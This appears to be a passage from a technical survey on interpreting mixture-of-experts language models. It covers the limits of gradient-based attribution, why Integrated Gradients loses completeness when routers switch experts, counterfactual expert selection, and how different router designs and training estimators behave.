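Removing an update can also move a margin while leaving the model's answer almost unchanged. Across three seeds, removing the update that the ledger ranked first moved the margin by 0.276 in SmolLM2 and 0.426 in Gemma. The next-token probabilities changed by a KL divergence of only 0.0016 in SmolLM2 and 0.0162 in Gemma, where zero means identical distributions.

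### Small slopes and large removals

A gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and removing a whole component is rarely a tiny change. If δ is the change in an activation, the effect on a smooth quantity m is

Δm = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. A gradient score keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first as a test of whether to trust the score. If the first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.24, the ratio is 0.8, and the true effect could be near 0.54 or near 0.06, depending on the second term's sign.

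In their experiments on how components affect a model's output, most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded. The component's own curvature was between 2 and 66 times smaller than the whole network's and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on it was worse than no correction. Computing the second term for the whole network takes one more backward pass. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The mathematics requires m to be smooth all the way from the old activation to the new one, so it doesn't hold if the selected experts change along the way.

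Saturation occurs when the slope is nearly zero at the starting point even though a large change would have a large effect. It can happen in attention. Suppose an attention step gives a weight of 0.98 to one earlier word and 0.02 to another, and the routing margin is 1 higher with all the weight on the first word than with all of it on the second. Because the first word already has nearly all the weight, the slope of the margin with respect to its match score is only 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, which makes the word look unimportant. If an edit lowers the match score by 6, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.12. In fact, the weight drops to 0.11 and the margin falls by 0.87.

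The usual remedy is to average gradients along a path between the changed input and the original one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes for a method called EAP-IG. In the attention example, the average slope along the path is 0.145, and multiplying it by 6 gives the right answer. But Nguyen found that in mixture-of-experts models, these averaged scores may not add up to the true change in output when the routers reselect experts along the path.

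How much these problems matter depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The rank correlation was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 in two families of small language models is therefore weak evidence about a much larger model, and a few real interventions on that model would be better.

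Javat and Kazakov removed internal components, and Li and colleagues removed sub-scores. Neither study tested how well token-level gradients predict the margin after a word in the prompt is replaced, although gradients are commonly used this way. Replacing a word changes the hidden state at that position from the bottom layer up, so it may move the model further from the point where the gradient is accurate than removing one component does.

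### Choosing features with the margin's gradient

Lasy and colleagues used the margin's gradient to choose the sparse autoencoder features on which they based their descriptions of experts. A feature with activation 4, along whose direction the margin has a slope of 0.05, scores 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so removing it should lower the margin by about 0.20. An expert with a margin of 0.15 over its rival should then no longer be selected. A feature with activation 20 and a slope of zero scores zero, however often it appears on the expert's tokens.

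They compared this score, averaged over tokens, with two simpler ways of choosing features. The first takes a feature's average activation on tokens that go to the expert and subtracts its average on all other tokens. It needs no gradient, but it also gives high scores to features that merely accompany the real cause. If an expert responds to opening brackets, for example, a feature for computer code would score well because code is full of brackets. The second is the shortcut based on cosine similarity with the expert's weight vector. This shortcut ignores the rival and how strongly the feature is active. It also skips the layer's attention step, since the autoencoders describe the hidden state before that step and the router reads it afterwards.

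For each method, Lasy and colleagues kept the top n features per expert and trained a linear classifier to predict from those features alone whether the router would select the expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that the classifier found. The gradient method gave the best predictions for every n at all five layers of gpt-oss-20b that they tested. The difference in average activation came second, ahead of cosine similarity. The three methods' scores converged when n was large, and improved only slowly beyond about 50 features. Many features apparently carry overlapping information about routing, so the choice of method matters mainly when only a few features are kept.

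This is evidence that the gradient finds features that predict selection. It doesn't show that removing them would change selection by the predicted amount, because the comparison didn't remove any. The gradient did better even though the test, if anything, favors the difference in average activation, which measures association directly. The scores also leave out whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. For the version with 128 active features per token, that was between 4% and 19% of the variance in the hidden state, depending on the layer.

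The finished descriptions were useful but far from complete. A separate language model used them to predict which passages contained tokens routed to a given expert, with an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE-1B-7B. Lists of the tokens most often routed to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. A predictor that always answered yes would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions that a language model wrote from whole passages, without features, reached 0.42. Lasy and colleagues credit the remaining gain to the features, but these scores don't measure how much of it comes from choosing those features by gradient.

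### Gradients and selection counts in Mixtral

Researchers also use gradients to study which experts matter across a whole prompt. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared gradient scores with selection counts in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight experts and selects two per token, so there are 256 layer-expert pairs. A pair's gradient score was the average absolute gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that expert's router weights. Siddiky ranked the pairs by each measure and counted how many it took to reach 80% of that measure's total.

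| Score | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, average over single prompts | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| Selection count, average over single prompts | 151.1 | 154.3 |
| Gradient, after averaging the scores of 10 prompts | 94 | 92 |
| Selection count, after averaging the scores of 10 prompts | 176 | 174 |

On single prompts, the gradients look about three times as concentrated as the counts, partly because of how Siddiky computed the totals. He rescaled the counts so that every layer has the same total. Since each token goes to two different experts, no expert can have more than half of its layer's total. The count-based figure therefore ranges from 52, if every token goes to the same two experts in each layer, to 205, if all experts are equally busy. The gradient figure can fall below 52 because the layers keep their different totals. The highest gradient score in the last layer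 was about 93 times as large as the highest in the first layer for benign prompts, and about 120 times as large for harmful ones, so most of the gradient total is probably in the final layers.

Comparing experts within a layer avoids this problem. Siddiky calculated an effective number of experts, which is 8 when all eight have equal scores and 1 when only one has a nonzero score. Calculated from counts, this number averaged 6.7 on benign prompts and 6.9 on harmful ones. Calculated from gradients, it was roughly 4.5 to 5.9 through most of the network and fell to 2.9 and 3.2 in the last layer. So gradients are also more concentrated than counts within layers, though by a smaller factor than the whole-model figures suggest.

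Averaging over ten prompts raised the gradient figure for benign prompts from 52.0 to 94, because the largest gradients fall on different experts for different prompts. Gradients for harmful prompts were less concentrated than those for benign prompts when measured one prompt at a time, but slightly more concentrated after averaging. With ten prompts per group, a difference of two pairs out of 256 is too small to support any conclusion about harmful prompts.

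A high count shows that an expert ran often, but the model might have done just as well without it. A gradient with respect to router weights measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in those weights, not to the loss of the expert. If one expert has nearly all the weight, a slight change in its logit hardly affects the layer's output, although removing the expert would take away almost the whole output. Siddiky takes absolute values only after the gradient has summed the contributions of all the tokens in a prompt, so an expert that raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others may get a small score because these effects cancel.

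Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested the link between counts and importance by removing experts from three other models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they ranked the experts running on the token by four statistics, including how often the router selects each expert overall. They then removed the highest-ranked expert, and separately the lowest-ranked one, and compared the increase in loss. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not reliably do more damage in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The gate weight on the token itself predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly, with an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations.

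Selection counts have nevertheless been useful in pruning, which means permanently deleting experts to make a model smaller. *FN-Prune* (2026) reports that selection frequency predicts the damage well enough for quality to decline smoothly when developers delete a moderate share of the experts. Engmann and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results, which is that when almost any deletion is harmless, a ranking can appear to work without identifying the experts that matter. In the OLMoE layers they tested from the first through the tenth, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to cutting the typical probability of the correct next token by about 8%. They leave open whether counts would be more informative in Mixtral, which has far fewer experts per layer than these three models.

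## What does a gradient miss when one expert replaces another?

The gradient of a layer's output leaves out the jump when one expert replaces another. The size of that jump depends on what the new expert computes, and the model doesn't run that expert before the switch.

### Regions and jumps

Top-k selection divides the space of hidden states into regions, one for each set of experts that the router can select. With 32 experts and k = 4, as in gpt-oss-20b, there are 35,960 possible sets. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that the boundaries between regions are flat because the logits are linear in the router's input. On each boundary, a selected and an unselected expert have equal logits. The boundary is perpendicular to the difference between their router weight vectors, which is also the gradient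 of the routing margin. Inside a region, the same experts run everywhere, so the layer is differentiable wherever those experts are.

Suppose expert i drops out at a boundary and expert j takes its place. Their logits are equal there, so expert j enters with the same gate weight g that expert i had. The other selected experts keep their weights too, because swapping two equal logits leaves the softmax denominator unchanged. If R stands for the weighted outputs of those other experts, the layer's output is g Eᵢ(x) + R just before the boundary and g Eⱼ(x) + R just after it. The difference is

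jump = g (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x))

In the three-expert router used earlier, g is 0.459 where experts 2 and 3 tie, so the output jumps by a little under half the difference between the two experts' outputs. If a router selects a single expert and gives it a weight of 1, the output jumps by the full difference. The jump is small if the two experts compute nearly the same thing, or if the expert at the cutoff has little weight, as is likely in a model that selects eight. The formula changes for routers that add a bias for selection only. Two experts can then tie on their biased scores while their unbiased scores differ, so the gate weight also changes at the boundary, and renormalization changes the other experts' weights too.

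Tran Huu and colleagues observed such a jump in a small image classifier with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They chose an input near a boundary in the third layer, moved it across in ever smaller steps and recorded the largest change in one output value. The change did not shrink to zero as the steps got smaller. It did shrink to zero in a copy with the same weights where experts just below the cutoff joined in gradually. They picked an input with a large jump, so the experiment doesn't measure how large jumps usually are. *ReMoE* (2024) likewise traces the discontinuity to the cutoff at the k-th largest value.

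Most switches involve only two experts. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that places where three or more experts tie at the cutoff take up a vanishing share of the space near boundaries, and that a hidden state drifting at random will almost surely reach a two-expert tie first. They also prove that once the drift's standard deviation in each direction equals the distance to the nearest boundary, the hidden state has hit a boundary with probability at least 32%. These results concern a single layer. In a full model, a switch in one layer abruptly changes the input to every later router, so one small edit to a prompt can change several selections at once.

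A derivative taken inside a region misses the jump, however close the point is to the boundary, because the formula for the layer's output in that region includes only the selected experts' outputs, not expert j's.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Averaging gradients along a path corrects for saturation, so one might hope that it also picks up jumps. The best-known method of this kind is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The analyst chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings made entirely of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and gives input entry i the score

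Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the quantity to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. It multiplies this average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 and returns a score of 1, equal to the change in the function. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

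Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers a function's total change from its slopes. A footnote in the original paper requires F to be continuous everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that continuity is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives zero. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Common networks without top-k selection usually meet these conditions, but a top-k layer is not Lipschitz continuous because two inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close while their outputs still differ by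 the full size of the jump.

The size of the error is easy to derive. Suppose the path crosses boundaries at α₁, α₂ and so on up to αₙ, and call the jumps in F at those points J₁ to Jₙ. Between two neighboring boundaries F is smooth, so the gradients there account for the whole change from just after the first boundary to just before the second. Adding up all the stretches gives

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) − (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)

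So the attributions sum to the change in output minus the jumps along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true change, and they advise adding points if it is further off. Adding points reduces the averaging error but never recovers a jump. The sum can also match the true change when the missing jumps cancel, for example if one switch raises F by 1 and a later one lowers it by 1.

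### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two experts, selects the one with the higher logit and gives it a weight of 1. Expert 1 returns its input x, and expert 2 returns x + 1. Expert 1's logit is always 0.6, expert 2's logit is x, and expert 2 wins ties. The layer therefore outputs x when x < 0.6 and x + 1 when x ≥ 0.6.

Along the path from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the boundary at x = 0.6, so Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope of 1 by a distance of 1 and gives x a score of 1. This score leaves out the jump of 1 at the boundary, and averaging over ten thousand points instead of ten doesn't change it. Two forward runs, one on each side of the boundary, reveal the jump. The output is 0.59 at x = 0.59 and 1.61 at x = 0.61, a rise of 1.02, whereas a slope of 1 would give only 0.02.

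One way to restore completeness is to run expert 2 along the whole path. The output is then x + 1 everywhere, so its value at the baseline is 1 instead of 0. The output rises by 1 along the path, which matches the attribution of 1. But this attribution is for a function that differs from the original layer on the first 60% of the path. It measures how much x matters given that expert 2 runs, and leaves out what x contributed by causing expert 2 to run.

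| Quantity explained | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Change | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, with the router free to choose | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output, with expert 2 held fixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 2's routing margin, x − 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that a routing margin doesn't have this problem at its own router. It passes through zero without a jump, and only its slope changes when a different expert becomes the rival. Integrated Gradients can therefore fully account for how the router's input moved the margin, but it misses how the resulting switch changed the output. For attributions to the words of a prompt, this guarantee holds only at the first mixture-of-experts layer, because a margin in a later layer, such as layer 20, can jump whenever an earlier router changes its selection.

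An analyst could also measure each jump and add it to the attributions. If there is only one input, it gets the whole jump, but with several inputs the jump has to be divided among them. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) do this in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, a method for explaining credit decisions from models that combine neural networks with decision trees. They split the function along the path into a continuous part and a part made of jumps. They apply Integrated Gradients to the continuous part and divide each jump among the inputs according to the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Decision trees usually split on one variable at a time, so that variable gets the whole jump. Their proof that this is the only allocation satisfying their axioms covers only such single-variable boundaries.

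A router's boundaries are slanted, because its logits depend on every entry of the hidden state. If we replace the jump J with a ramp in the routing margin and make the ramp steeper and steeper, input i receives

J nᵢ Δxᵢ / Σₖ nₖ Δxₖ

where n is the margin's gradient and Δx is the move from baseline to input. Suppose both inputs rise by 1 and the jump is 1. With a margin gradient of (2, 1), the inputs get two-thirds and one-third. With (2, −1), they get 2 and −1, because the second input worked against the switch. This is a reasonable rule, but it depends on the choice of ramp. Merrill and colleagues point out that other continuous approximations of the same jump produce different allocations.

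Finding the jumps in a language model is also laborious. OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers, so a 100-token prompt involves 1,600 selections at every point on the path, and each may change many times between the baseline and the input.

### How much is missing in a real model

Nguyen measured the completeness error on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 60 short factual questions and the model's own answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen attributed the model's raw score for each answer token along a path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. In one version, the routers chose experts again at every point on the path. In the other, they kept the experts chosen for the real input, and only the gate weights varied.

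For each question, Nguyen took the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in score, added up these gaps over the answer's tokens and divided by the total size of the changes. A result of 0% means exact completeness, and anything above 100% means the error is larger than the change the attributions should explain. When the routers selected experts again, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the selection held fixed, the median fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Holding the selection fixed gave the smaller error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

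A coding mistake probably didn't cause the error, because the same code reproduced a linear model's exact attributions to within 0.001%. Nguyen concludes that expert selection is the main source. The comparison supports this, since the two versions differ only in whether the routers choose again, but the figures don't measure the jumps directly. The error rose and then fell as the number of steps grew, whereas it would have settled at a fixed level if jumps were the only problem. The averages had therefore not converged, and part of the 47% error at 200 steps must come from taking too few points.

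The remaining 17% also has another cause, because no selection changes in that version. Nguyen ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked words in stages. Its discrete choices determine the order in which it fills them in, and the test kept that order fixed. The error was still 26% at 128 steps and 18% at 256, and an instruction-tuned version still had an error of 13% at 2,048. So slow convergence alone may leave errors of this size. The all-zero baseline may contribute to the slow convergence. RMSNorm removes most of the effect of a vector's length, so the first layer receives nearly the same input at half the real embedding's length as at its full length. Much of the change then happens close to zero, where few of the evenly spaced steps fall.

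Pilot runs on two more models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, gave less clear results. The error with free routing was again large and erratic. Fixing the selection changed the error substantially, but it didn't settle at a low level with either free or fixed routing. Nguyen mentions other, unnamed architectures on which the error levels off with free routing and nearly vanishes with fixed routing, as the one-dimensional example predicts.

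The large errors in Nguyen's experiment on OLMoE do not necessarily conflict with the finding by Engmann and colleagues that removing most of a token's experts in that model barely raises the average loss. Nguyen's path starts from embeddings that match no text, and every token in every layer can change experts several times before the path reaches the real prompt. An error of 47% over such a long path is little evidence of how much one switch matters after a small edit.

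Incomplete attributions can still rank tokens usefully. Nguyen removed up to 12 tokens in order of attribution and tracked how the score for the answer token fell, then repeated this with five random orders. The attribution order did better than the random ones for 91% of answer tokens. In the reverse test, which reveals tokens instead of removing them, it did better for 78%. Completeness error was only weakly related to a ranking's performance, with rank correlations of −0.26 for removing tokens and −0.22 for revealing them. A random order is easy to beat, so these results don't show that the rankings are accurate in detail, but they do show that a failed completeness check is a poor reason to discard a ranking. Passing the check would not prove much either, because complete, linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some tasks, according to a theorem Nguyen cites.

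An analyst who only wants to know which words mattered most can therefore use Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, ideally with a deletion test. But a statement such as "this word accounts for 30% of the score" is reliable only if the attributions add up to the right total, and on OLMoE their total is often far off.

### What the unselected experts could have done

A gradient doesn't show whether an unselected expert would have greatly improved the prediction or made no difference. Finding out requires forcing the model to use that expert, then running the remaining layers.

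Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for whole sets of experts in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. Their main tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts per token, on difficult mathematics problems. They had the model write solutions and kept one verified correct solution per problem. At each token, they took the 32 experts with the highest logits in the last mixture-of-experts layer and drew 32 alternative sets, each time adding random noise to those logits and selecting the top eight. Each set therefore took as much compute to run as the router's own choice. For each set, they recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model with nothing else changed and recorded the probability of the correct solution's next token.

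They then grouped the tokens by the average probability that the 32 alternatives gave to the correct next token. They called tokens confident if this average was above 90%, fragile if it was 50% or less, and ambiguous otherwise.

| Token group | Share of tokens | Router's own set was the best | Probability with the router's own set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
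| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the choice of experts hardly affected the prediction. On fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability of the correct next token by 20.4 percentage points on average. The router's own set was the best for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, below the 3% expected if all 33 candidates were equally likely to be best. But it ranked in the top ten for 36.7% of them, compared with 30.3% by chance. The router's choice tended to be middling, while the noisy alternatives included both much better and much worse sets.

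This pattern fits the earlier evidence that most expert removals are harmless. An average over all tokens mostly reflects those on which the model is confident, and for these, many different sets of experts give almost the same prediction. Jumps in the prediction are likely to matter most for the small share of tokens on which the model is unsure, which may be the ones an analyst most wants to explain.

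The result appeared in several layers and models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gain from the best set on fragile tokens was 11.4 points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B, it was 11.8, 24.9 and 20.8 points, respectively. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 21.2 points.

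These gains are larger than a better router could achieve, because Yoon and colleagues identified the best set after seeing the correct next token. The highest of 33 varied results will be well above the average even if nothing in the hidden state indicates which set will do best. Yoon and colleagues also note that some tokens in a correct solution may have been lucky picks, in which case their low probability was reasonable.

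To test whether a router could find any of the better sets of experts in advance, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router in the last layer, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer sets that had lowered the loss on hard tokens. The training data came from about 2,000 correct solutions. On two collections of competition mathematics problems, both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The 95% confidence bands separated over only part of the range of attempts, and Yoon and colleagues describe the result as a minimal check that such an improvement exists. On the original solutions, the new router picked the best set for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, so it could learn to find some of the missed sets but still missed nearly all of them.

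Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to training. The prediction loss evaluates only the experts that ran, and balancing penalties depend on how often the router uses each expert, so neither can be used to tell which other set would have done better on a particular token. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* cites this gap and adds a training signal based on each token's prediction error. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was about 2.3 points higher for Granite 3.1 and 0.5 points higher for OLMoE than with a router that had the same number of extra parameters. The signal teaches the router to predict errors, but it also comes from the experts that ran, so it doesn't measure what an unselected expert would have done.

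Yoon and colleagues changed the expert selection in one layer at a time, so it remains unknown whether the gains would add up or cancel out if several layers switched experts together.

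## Which routers have no usable gradient, and can a substitute be used?

A router can have a gradient even if it wasn't trained with gradients. A gradient-based explanation uses the slope of a score or margin with respect to the hidden state, and that slope exists wherever the score varies smoothly.

### Learned scores, groups and biases

The usual routing rule applies a learned linear map and then selects the top k experts, so the routing margin has the gradient wₑ − wᵣ. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) cites Mixtral and Qwen3 as examples of this rule, and OLMoE and the gpt-oss models also use it.

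*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the technical report on an open scientific model with a trillion parameters, describes a variant that splits each layer's experts into eight groups and selects the best expert in each, so an expert competes only within its own group. Suppose the four-expert toy layer, with logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, has experts 1 and 2 in one group and experts 3 and 4 in the other. Expert 3 then runs with a logit of 1.4, while expert 2 does not run with 1.5. Expert 2's margin is −0.5, because it is measured against expert 1. The usual top-2 formula would give +0.1 and wrongly imply that expert 2 runs.

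A rule, rather than gradient training, sets DeepSeek-V3's selection biases, which DeepSeek-V4 keeps. After each batch of training text, the rule moves each bias up or down by a fixed step, as *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. In *DeepSeek-V4* the step was 0.001. An expert's margin still has a simple derivative with respect to its bias. If the model adds the bias last, the derivative is 1, so raising the bias by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.01.

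### Fixed centroids

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *Moirai-MoE*, a forecasting model whose router has no learned weight matrix. They grouped hidden states from an earlier model, Moirai, using k-means, which represents each cluster by its average, or centroid. Each of the 32 experts in a layer has one centroid, and the distances from a token's hidden state to the centroids determine which two experts run. Even if the centroids then stay fixed, those distances still vary smoothly with the hidden state.

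Suppose the nearest centroids win. (The published formula has no minus sign in front of the distance, so read literally it would select the farthest.) With the negative distance as the score, the margin's gradient is

∇mₑ = (cₑ − x)/‖cₑ − x‖ − (cᵣ − x)/‖cᵣ − x‖

where cₑ and cᵣ are the centroids of the expert and its rival. Each term is an arrow of length one pointing from the hidden state to a centroid. If x is (1, 0.8), the expert's centroid is (1.2, 1.0) and the rival's is (0.6, 0.9), the distances are 0.283 and 0.412, so the margin is 0.129. Its gradient is (1.68, 0.46). Raising the first entry of x by 0.1 should therefore add 0.168 to the margin, and in fact adds 0.157. The formula fails only if x lies exactly on a centroid.

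A model can also learn its centroids during training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports small language models that do this and select experts by cosine similarity. Moving tokens towards the centroid of an expert associated with time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Scores from learned and fixed centroids both have a gradient with respect to the hidden state.

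*Mixture-of-Clustered-Experts* (2025) has a gradient for its choice of expert group, but it runs through a separate embedding model. That model turns the whole input into one vector, and the nearest k-means centroid determines which group of experts is available to all the input's tokens. An ordinary router then selects experts within the group. The main model's hidden states aren't used to choose the group, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. To find out which words moved the input toward a group, an analyst has to run the backward pass through the embedding model.

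### Tokens that compete for places

*Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* mentions Expert Choice, a 2022 design in which each expert selects tokens, as one alternative to ordinary top-k. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and tokens A, B and C score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The expert takes A and B. If token D joins the batch with a score of 0.8, the expert takes A and D instead, although nothing about B has changed.

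The margin still has a gradient, but it also depends on the competing token. With linear scores, the gradient of B's margin over C is wₑ with respect to B's hidden state and −wₑ with respect to C's. An explanation that credits only B and the tokens B attends to would miss C's effect. The competing token may come from someone else's prompt in the same batch, or from later in the same text. This makes the rule awkward for models that write one token at a time, since the later tokens don't exist yet. DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss all select experts separately for each token, so their tokens don't compete unless the system caps the number of tokens per expert, as some do.

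### Lookup by token identity

The first three mixture-of-experts layers in both versions of *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash and Pro, use hash routing. A fixed function assigns six experts to each token ID, the number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. The selection uses no logits, so it has no margin and no gradient with respect to the hidden state. Abraha and Lucet's objection to gradient methods is correct for the selection step in these layers. The other 40 layers of Flash and 58 of Pro score their experts in the usual way.

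Even in the hash layers, the gate weights have gradients. In the calculation documented by FlashInfer, a software library for running such models, the table supplies the experts. Each expert's weight is the square root of the softplus of its router logit, divided by the sum of these values over the selected experts. The surrounding words can therefore change how much each expert contributes, but not which experts run.

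This selection is also the easiest to explain, because the token's ID fully determines it. Replacing one token with another can change up to 18 experts at that position across the three layers. The lookup table shows these changes, but a gradient with respect to the token's embedding does not.

| Selection rule | What sets it | Slope of the selection margin in the hidden state | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
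| Linear scores, top-k | Gradient training | Yes | gpt-oss, Qwen3, Mixtral, OLMoE |
| Linear scores, best expert in each group | Gradient training | Yes, against a rival in the same group | Intern-S1-Pro |
| Learned scores plus a selection bias | Gradient training for the scores, a load rule for the bias | Yes | DeepSeek-V3, most layers of DeepSeek-V4 |
| Distance to k-means centroids | Clustering | Yes | Moirai-MoE |
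| Experts select tokens | Gradient training | Yes, including slopes in other tokens' hidden states | Expert Choice |
| Lookup by token ID | A function fixed in advance | None | First three layers of DeepSeek-V4 |

The training procedure can also differ from the finished model in ways that don't affect the finished model's gradients. When DeepSeek-V4's training became unstable, its developers temporarily used an older copy of the weights to select experts and the current weights to compute everything else. The finished model uses one set of weights for both.

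### Hard choice forwards, soft derivative backwards

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) points out that conventional training drops the part of the derivative that comes from changes in the selected set of experts. The remaining gradient is exact away from ties, but training has to compare different settings of the router's weights. Selection jumps as those weights change, just as it does when the input changes. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) notes that two nearly identical routers can therefore select different experts. The conventional gradient doesn't measure the effect of such a switch.

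The straight-through estimator supplies a made-up derivative for the discrete step. It works as follows:

1. Compute the router logits and a hard mask z, which is 1 for each selected expert and 0 for the others.
2. Compute a soft mask m from the same logits, for example their softmax probabilities.
3. Use z in the forward pass, so the model selects experts exactly as before.
4. In the backward pass, use the derivative of m wherever the chain rule calls for the derivative of z.

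In code, this is one expression, stopgrad(z − m) + m, where stopgrad treats its contents as a constant. The two copies of m cancel in the forward pass and leave z. In the backward pass, only the last m has a derivative. The result combines values from the hard layer with slopes from the soft one, so it is generally not the gradient of either layer.

*DOT-MoE* (2026) uses this method when converting an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, both to divide neurons among experts and to train the router. *Intern-S1-Pro* also uses it, with the normalized weights of the selected experts in the forward pass and the slopes of a softmax over all experts in the backward pass. Every logit gets a gradient, including the logits of experts that didn't run. But the formula contains only the outputs of the selected experts, so the gradient for an unselected expert doesn't depend on what that expert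 would have computed.

### Crediting experts that did not run

DenseMixer, a training method from 2026, runs every expert during training but uses only the selected ones for the layer's output. Its backward pass treats the selection step as if every expert had been selected, so each expert's output affects the router's gradient. Zhao and colleagues' version of the gradient formula has an additional term for the selected experts. The method takes a lot of compute. On Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 experts in each layer, it runs 15 times as many experts. DefaultMoE uses less compute by substituting approximations for the outputs of the unselected experts.

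ProbMoE, by Zhao and colleagues, instead selects experts randomly during training. The probability of drawing a set of k experts is proportional to the exponential of the sum of their logits. In the three-expert toy router, with logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.82, top-2 selection always runs experts 1 and 3. ProbMoE would draw that pair with probability 0.36, experts 1 and 2 with probability 0.35, and experts 2 and 3 with probability 0.29. Adding up the sets that contain each expert gives selection probabilities of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.65. These vary smoothly with the logits, and the backward pass uses their slopes. Only the sampled experts run at each step, but over many steps these include experts that top-k selection would narrowly exclude. After training, the model goes back to selecting the k highest logits.

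Zhao and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE on separate tasks. The table gives the Qwen1.5-MoE scores, including those for ReMoE, which replaces top-k selection with a continuous rule.

| Training method | Mathematics | Law | Translation | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router kept fixed | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Conventional gradient | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
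| DefaultMoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| ReMoE | 46.3 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

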